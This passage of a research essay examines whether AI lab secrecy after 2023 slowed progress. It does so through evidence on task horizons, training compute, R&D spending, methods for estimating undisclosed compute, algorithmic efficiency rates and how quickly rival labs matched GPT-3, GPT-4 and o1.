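### Evidence from work inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in the companies' own work. The horizon was the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios for that date imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

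The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's study of coding agents in its own research. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run models. The 46% figure suggests a horizon of about two to four hours, or slightly less, at 50% success, so the gap between METR's tasks and real work looks much smaller at 50% than at 80%.

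The 80% figures are also less dependable. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the easiest and hardest tasks separately. Improvement on very hard tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve and shorten a model's 80% horizon. Critics also told Naam that the ECI may be a poor basis for the projections and that some tasks at the companies may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

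A constant gap, even one as large as Naam's, would not change the doubling times. Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that continues, METR's recent doubling times overstate progress on real research work, and the speedup since 2024 may be partly confined to tasks that a program can score. These four months of data provide no baseline for the years before GPT-4.

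## How far training compute and spending rose

Benchmark scores and the length of tasks that models could complete kept rising after GPT-4. If secrecy slowed progress, compute is the input most likely to have hidden the effect, because companies spent far more on it every year. But the best models of the following two and a half years took surprisingly little more compute to train than GPT-4 did. Much of the growth in spending went into experiments and running models for customers.

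### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Spending accounts for most of the increase. The cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown roughly 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives about fivefold growth a year.

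The fivefold rate can't show whether growth changed in 2023, because Epoch fitted one trend to the whole period. The trend also follows the models that used the most compute, which were not always the most capable.

Comparing OpenAI's main models gives a different result. GPT-3's training compute can be calculated from its published details. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens require about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. *GPT-4 Predictions* takes the same figure from Epoch's data. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (90% interval 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵) and about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (range 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶). The growth rates below are calculated from these estimates and the models' release dates.

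| Models compared | Total increase | Years between releases | Growth per year | Growth per year at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67-fold | 2.8 | 4.5-fold | 3.2 to 5.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 3.1-fold | 2.4 | 1.6-fold | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 24-fold | 2.3 | 3.9-fold | 2.9 to 5.9 |

The extremes for Grok 4 allow only for the uncertainty about GPT-4.

Training compute grew much more slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and errors in the estimates probably don't explain the difference. Even if GPT-5 used as much as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would have grown only 2.6-fold a year after GPT-4. The slowdown would disappear only if GPT-5's compute were near the top of its estimated range and GPT-4's were near the bottom.

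Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model it lists. Counting Grok 4, training compute grew almost as fast after GPT-4 as before it. But Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and was no better. In Epoch's December 2025 scores, Grok 4 had 147.4 points on the ECI, compared with 148.8 for OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier, and 150 for GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 3, its predecessor, is a clearer example of a large training run that did not produce the best model. It used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored 138.7, below the 142.3 of OpenAI's o1, which had come out first.

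If the frontier means the most capable models, the slower rate is the relevant one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models of the previous two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. Between 2023 and August 2025, the best models kept improving even though the compute used in their final training runs grew more slowly than before. If secrecy did slow progress in that period, larger final training runs are a poor explanation for why the slowdown wasn't visible.

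The slow growth in training compute up to GPT-5 may have been temporary. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so the slow rate may not hold for 2026.

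### What a final training run leaves out

These estimates cover the final training run, the one that produces the released model. That became a worse measure of investment after 2023.

One reason is reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most labs spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates very roughly that they let a lab get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

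Post-training compute can grow a lot without changing total training compute much. If a lab raises it tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total rises by only 9%. Epoch cites one estimate that labs are scaling up post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch therefore doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

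OpenAI's new training methods needed extensive testing, which takes more time and experimental compute on bigger models, and OpenAI had too little of either to apply the methods to a larger GPT-5. It also needed suitable training problems and was under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. Epoch concludes that OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

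Experiments are a much larger omission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only around $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, training data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion is approximate. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion yearly charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. A longer period would raise the total and make the final runs an even smaller share of it.

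Final training runs also accounted for a minority of research compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose that spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the disclosed amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. The final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. These percentages measure spending and probably understate the final runs' share of the actual computing, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

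Growth in research compute could hide a slowdown caused by secrecy, because more experiments can produce the ideas that a lab no longer gets from its rivals' papers. But secrecy also leads labs to repeat their rivals' experiments, so it could have caused part of that growth.

A final run can also depend on compute used to train another model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash therefore implicitly includes Pro's training compute. A lab that uses a large model to produce training data for a small one can release an excellent model with a final run that uses relatively little compute.

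### Computing capacity, money and staff

A lab's total computing capacity covers experiments, final training runs and inference. OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's figures into the equivalent of 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year, compared with 1.6-fold growth in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

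Much of the new capacity served customers. Research and development took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half of its compute in 2025. Together with the growth in capacity during 2025, those shares suggest that research compute roughly tripled. Spending on it rose less, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, partly because newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

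| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on research compute | 1.8-fold | 2024 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on all compute | 4-fold | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital expenditure of five large cloud companies | 1.7-fold | Since GPT-4's release |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold | 2023 |
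| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |

Anthropic started from a much lower base than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from projections that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year, and Epoch AI expected it to reach $50 billion in 2026.

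The cloud companies in the table are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* extrapolates their combined capital expenditure to $770 billion in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported that they spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly on that trend. These totals are a loose guide to frontier research because they include spending on ordinary cloud services, and most AI chips probably don't serve the leading labs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore increase their compute faster than the world total grows, though this will get harder as their share rises.

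Some contracts imply much more growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spending that much would take 20 years at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. But compute that Anthropic has yet to receive can't have hidden a slowdown in the scores so far.

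Staff numbers rose more slowly than compute. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly staff growth at 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind, using figures that include estimates from market research firms. Epoch's counts, which rely on media reports, give 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. All these figures count employees of every kind, so a company that hired many salespeople would appear to have expanded its research. They also leave out work that AI does for researchers. Epoch found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

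Almost none of these series begins before 2023, so their growth rates for 2023 to 2026 can't show by themselves whether an input sped up enough to hide any harm secrecy did to progress. There is a hint in the chip figures, which show that new computing capacity surged in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown more slowly since. The record for training compute is longer. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year across AI models since 2010. The fivefold rate for language models is only slightly faster, so the largest training runs seem to have stayed close to a trend that began long before labs became secretive.

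It is also unclear how much of the compute used to answer questions affected the test scores. The spending figures combine compute for serving more customers, which doesn't make any model more capable, with compute for longer reasoning, which can raise scores. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so labs could generate longer answers without spending more.

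### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Secrecy has limited the spread of methods and weakened the evidence on training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and graded its confidence in each estimate. It gave its top grade to nine of them, mostly models whose developers had disclosed their size and training data. None of the 19 models on the list from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the top grade.

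Where a developer gives no parameter or token count, analysts try to reconstruct the compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilization

Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, at 30% to 50% for large runs. Unconfirmed reports say GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, 95 days and 33% utilization gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch's estimate, though every number in that calculation is second-hand or assumed. With 50% utilization, the result would be 3.2 × 10²⁵.

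For some models, training compute can be estimated only from a remark about cost. The French company Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large. Epoch assumed that it spent the full €20 million at €1.90 per H100-hour, or about 10.5 million hours. At 30% utilization, that gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch relied on a comment from Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The resulting range, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, is too wide to show whether the model used less compute than GPT-4 or nearly five times as much.

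When even those clues are missing, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve of how scores rise with compute. It then estimates how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score, and takes the median across all the benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

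The errors depend partly on how efficiently a model was trained. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴ from its scores because DeepSeek had got more out of its compute than the developers of the comparison models.

An inefficient model should produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low, and GPT-4.5 may be an example. Epoch estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its scores. For its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch instead used hardware evidence to estimate that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, four times the score-based estimate. Even the low ends give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilization. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew 1.8-fold a year by the score-based estimate and 3.6-fold by the hardware calculation.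 Mertens and colleagues also found GPT-4.5 inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

Using a score-based compute estimate to measure algorithmic efficiency is circular. Suppose the comparison models need compute f(S) to reach a score S. A natural measure of the efficiency of another model that scores S is f(S) divided by the compute it actually used. If that compute is unknown and an analyst fills it in as f(S), the result is 1 for every model, regardless of how efficiently it was trained.

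Claude 3 Opus shows how easily this could mislead. It was the first model to beat GPT-4 on the ECI, by 0.8 points. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure was "imputed from benchmark scores", so comparing it with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ can't establish that Anthropic matched GPT-4 with a quarter less compute a year later. Anthropic could have used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP very skilfully or 3.2 × 10²⁵ wastefully, and the same scores would have given the same estimate. Epoch adds that the model's compute was known to be similar to GPT-4's, which is separate evidence but too vague to reveal a modest change in efficiency in either direction.

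Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are especially misleading for the secrecy question because they would hide the effect of secrecy. A lab that lacked its rivals' best methods would get lower scores from the same compute. A score-based estimate would then understate the lab's compute and make its efficiency look normal. Epoch AI labels these estimates and warns analysts to leave them out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

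Following that advice excludes most of the leading closed models of 2024, because the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o also came from benchmark scores. Epoch gave no training compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a reasoning model's scores also reflect its inference compute.

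## Whether algorithmic efficiency slowed

OpenAI's training compute grew much more slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet its models kept improving. The improvement must have come largely from better methods and data, or from more computation per answer. If labs slowed down because their rivals stopped publishing, the slowdown should appear first in algorithmic efficiency, because a lab can keep raising its benchmark scores for years by buying more chips.

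No estimate shows a clear fall in efficiency growth after 2023. But the evidence can't rule out a moderate one, because researchers have mostly measured models whose developers disclose their training compute, and the leading labs no longer do.

### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

An efficiency gain is a ratio of two amounts of training compute. If an older method needs C_old FLOP to reach a given score and a newer one needs C_new, then

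G = C_old / C_new and g = G^(1/T)

Here G is the total gain, T is the number of years between the two methods, and g is the gain per year. Suppose a lab needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score in 2023 but only 2 × 10²⁴ in 2025. The total gain is fourfold, or twofold a year, so the compute needed halves every 12 months.

The lab could also keep using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and train a better model. If the fourfold gain held at every scale, that model would match one trained with the 2023 method on 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many estimates assume that gains hold at every scale, and this assumption matters a great deal.

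### Estimates that end in 2023

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted a formula equivalent to

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

L is a model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and Y is its release date. The constants p and q set how quickly better methods reduce the error when model and dataset size are fixed. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3).

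The formula keeps p and q constant, so it gives one rate for the whole period and could not reveal a slowdown. The data also end in the year that OpenAI published its GPT-4 report. Recent summaries still rely on evidence this old. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its estimate that efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year.

The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. The assumption was more reasonable when labs could read each other's methods. The formula would average away the differences that secrecy might create between labs if it were applied to models released after 2023.

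In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, and measured how much extra compute the models needed when an improvement was missing. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with rough allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies about 22,000-fold over the same years.

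Most of the difference comes from scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
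| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The total corresponds to about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat slower than Ho and colleagues' rate but within their interval. It is fragile because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice as high.

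Some efficiency gains depend on scale, so they rise as labs buy more chips, even if nobody has a new idea. This makes the periods before and after 2023 hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem using mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of a series of ever larger models of this kind improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, where its advantage stays at about twofold.

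After 2023, the bias could run in either direction. OpenAI's training compute grew more slowly after GPT-4, so gains of this kind should have slowed there even if new ideas arrived as fast as before. Smaller developers that were still scaling up quickly would have kept getting new gains from old ideas every year.

### Estimates from more recent models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated efficiency from the same ability scores that underlie the ECI. It used the formula

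ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, of four models each. Models within a family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. LLaMA 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly gain. Across all three families, the intervals for the yearly gain run from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

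MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster gains. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average of the lines implies a 60-fold gain.

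Trend lines fitted to so few points can give absurd results. In one example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. It notes that the same rate sustained for a year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

A deeper problem is that MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an ability that some model already has. One way to do this is distillation, where a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an example from before ChatGPT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Catch-up progress could therefore speed up even if frontier labs were running short of new ideas, as long as they kept releasing strong models for others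 to learn from. One commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thought the estimate was too high even for catch-up progress, but also thought threefold a year was too low.

Other recent estimates are closer to the old rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score. It used only open-weight models, to reduce price distortions from changes in companies' profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, but this is a gain in the cost of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training.

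Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained the models themselves, so they didn't have to guess how much compute was used. They combined model designs and datasets that developers released publicly between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. The best-known public data of 2025 gave a 12-fold gain over that of 2019, and the newer model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a similar figure, about 1.6-fold a year, but with data and model size held fixed.

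| Estimate | Models or methods from | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | None given |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
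| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2-fold on a science test | 1.5 to 6.8 |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the apparent speedup from top to bottom may not be real. The rates also differ by more than any plausible effect of secrecy. None of these studies applies one method separately to the years before and after March 2023.

The more recent estimates also describe open developers better than secretive ones. Patel and Han tested only public methods and data, so their result can't reflect anything OpenAI or Anthropic kept secret. Most of their datasets were differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. *The Price of Progress* deliberately excluded closed models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included them in its capability scores but relied on Meta's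 published details to calculate k. When closed models are included, their compute has been estimated by outsiders, and estimates inferred from benchmark scores are circular when used to measure efficiency.

This bias matters because secrecy affects open-weight and frontier models differently. Steady gains among open-weight models are therefore good evidence that public research stayed productive after 2023, but only indirect evidence about the frontier.

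Two OpenAI models allow a comparison within a single lab that became secretive. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. It scores far higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI estimates from this that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI clearly kept finding better methods, but a five-year average can't show whether it found them faster before 2023 or after.

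### Differences between developers

If secrecy stops good methods from spreading, some developers should get much more out of their compute than others. Mertens and colleagues found such gaps among the 809 models in their "secret sauce" study. The table gives each company's efficiency relative to small developers. The 95% intervals come from the published standard errors and leave out uncertainty about the effect of compute.

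| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61-fold | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10-fold | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9-fold | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6-fold | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5-fold | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2-fold | 0.6 to 8 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic are almost useless because Mertens and colleagues had few models from either company. Only 16 of their 809 models depend on outside estimates of size and token counts, so the largest closed models contribute little to the results.

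Microsoft's lead may not come from a secret method either. Epoch AI gives the company's Phi models as an example of how synthetic data (text written by other models) can improve a small model. As with distillation, the compute used to train and run those other models doesn't count towards the small model's total. Efficiency also varies widely between models from the same company, where staff can share everything. After adjusting for compute, company and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that variation comes from specialised training, and some is probably luck.

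Gaps between developers would be better evidence that secrecy slowed progress if they had widened after 2023. The study had too few models to estimate how each company's advantage changed over time, so it can't show whether they did.

Mertens and colleagues estimated how the shared efficiency gain changed over time, and their result is the closest any study comes to finding a slowdown. They divided their models into three periods, the first ending in September 2023. Models from October 2023 to June 2024 were about 7.8 times as efficient as those from the first period, and models from July 2024 to March 2025 were about 7.5 times as efficient. In these estimates, the whole shared gain had arrived by the middle period, and shared progress then stopped.

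This plateau is weak evidence of a slowdown. It doesn't appear among the ten major developers, whose shared gain went from about 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold, although neither figure is distinguishable from no gain. Outside users adapted most of the other models from a smaller number of base models, and a change in the mix of such models could move the average. The study has no data from before October 2022, so it can't show whether a pause of this length was unusual.

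OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and leading labs then put much of their effort into reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out. The timing suggests that efficiency gains in other models may have paused because researchers had moved to more promising work on reasoning models, though labs may instead have run out of shared ideas.

### Whether reasoning training counts

Whether efficiency kept rising after 2023 depends largely on how one counts reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from. Epoch fitted a curve of how the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose with pre-training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Reasoning training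 probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Two mathematics tests gave gains of roughly the same size, as did a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates from that comparison ranged from no gain to 100-fold, and they depend on the assumption that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. A tenfold gain equals more than two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. The gain was uneven, however, and reasoning models did hardly better than others on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked.

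By the usual definition this is an efficiency gain, since the model reaches a higher score with almost the same training compute. But reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The philosopher Toby Ord has therefore treated reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make longer answers useful, which improves a model but takes much more compute every time someone uses it. However, reasoning models still outperform the models they were built from when users turn the long thinking off. Epoch used this to attribute roughly half of the gain to better training and half to longer thinking.

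The effect on the result is clearest with GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. At the paper's average k, that rise of 1.05 would take about 520 times as much compute with unchanged methods. OpenAI's training compute rose only about 3.1-fold, so better methods and data must account for the remaining factor of about 165. Neither the paper nor Epoch makes this calculation. The table shows what remains of that factor after removing some or all of a tenfold gain from reasoning, which is split into two equal factors of about 3.2.

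| Treatment of reasoning | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | 165-fold | 8.4-fold |
| Count better training but not longer thinking | 52-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Count none of it | 16.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

For the question of secrecy, it makes most sense to count the better training but not the longer thinking. Reasoning training is an idea that one lab can discover and withhold from others, while longer thinking is mostly a matter of buying more compute. But only the bottom row is comparable with Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold figure, because they excluded everything done to a model after pre-training. If either of the other rows were compared with their figure, the change in definition would create an apparent speedup. Labs also had useful post-training techniques before 2023. Epoch AI cites a 2023 survey which estimated that a single technique typically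 improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30.

On the like-for-like comparison, efficiency at OpenAI rose at about its old rate, but a modestly higher estimate of the gain from reasoning would change that result. The tenfold estimate comes from early reasoning models, and OpenAI had almost another year to improve its methods before releasing GPT-5. If reasoning gave more than about a 15-fold gain by then, the other gains were slower than 2.7-fold a year.

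Evidence from GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, suggests that efficiency gains were slower than Ho and colleagues' rate. Reaching its ability score of 2.09 with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 18 times GPT-4's training compute. The hardware-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about 12 times GPT-4's, so efficiency improved only 1.5-fold in two years, or 1.2-fold a year. The low end of that compute estimate gives a gain of 2.1-fold a year, which is still below Ho and colleagues' rate. But one disappointing model is weak evidence of a trend.

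### How large a fall the evidence allows

The figures for GPT-5 make a collapse in efficiency gains unlikely, as long as gains from reasoning are included. Efficiency would still have improved about 2.4-fold a year if GPT-5 used the most compute Epoch's range allows, GPT-4 used the least, and compute helped as much as it did for LLaMA 2. Under those assumptions, however, a tenfold gain from reasoning would explain all of the improvement.

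People inside the labs have better data but have published only guesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the rate of algorithmic progress in 2025 at "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy has used threefold a year for post-training alone, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate given without reasons. Epoch's best guess for all training, made by Ho, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but is unsure how fast it was before post-training became so important.

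The newest review, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), doesn't settle whether efficiency growth slowed. To study whether AI research could speed itself up, it pools four estimates of efficiency growth into a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Three of the four rest mainly on work from before 2023, and one of those concerns image recognition. The fourth is the estimate from open-weight prices.

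A moderate slowdown from secrecy would fit easily within that range. If closed labs' efficiency had grown threefold a year with open publication and now grows twofold, almost every interval in these studies would include both rates. Tadepalli calls for better data on frontier models, which only the labs could supply. A lab could train models with its 2022 recipe and its current one at several scales and compare the results, as Patel and Han did with public recipes. This would also show how much of the gain depends on scale, which no outsider can afford to measure at the size of a frontier model.

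## How quickly withheld methods reached other labs

Outsiders can see when one lab's model matches another's, even though they can't see how efficiently closed labs train their models. The delay before a match shows roughly how long a withheld method kept its owner ahead, because a lab that matches a model has either learned the method or found something about as good. The shorter the delay, the less secrecy can have slowed progress at the frontier.

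OpenAI published GPT-3's method, withheld GPT-4's, and revealed only the general idea behind o1, its first reasoning model, so the three releases can be compared. The GPT-3 dates below come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities. The other intervals are calculated from the ECI scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

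| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | March 2023 | September 2024 |
| Method | Published | Withheld | General idea only |
| First match by another lab | DeepMind's Gopher, trained after 7 months | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released after almost 12 months | DeepSeek's R1, released after 4 months |
| First match with open weights | Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months | DeepSeek's R1, after 4 months |

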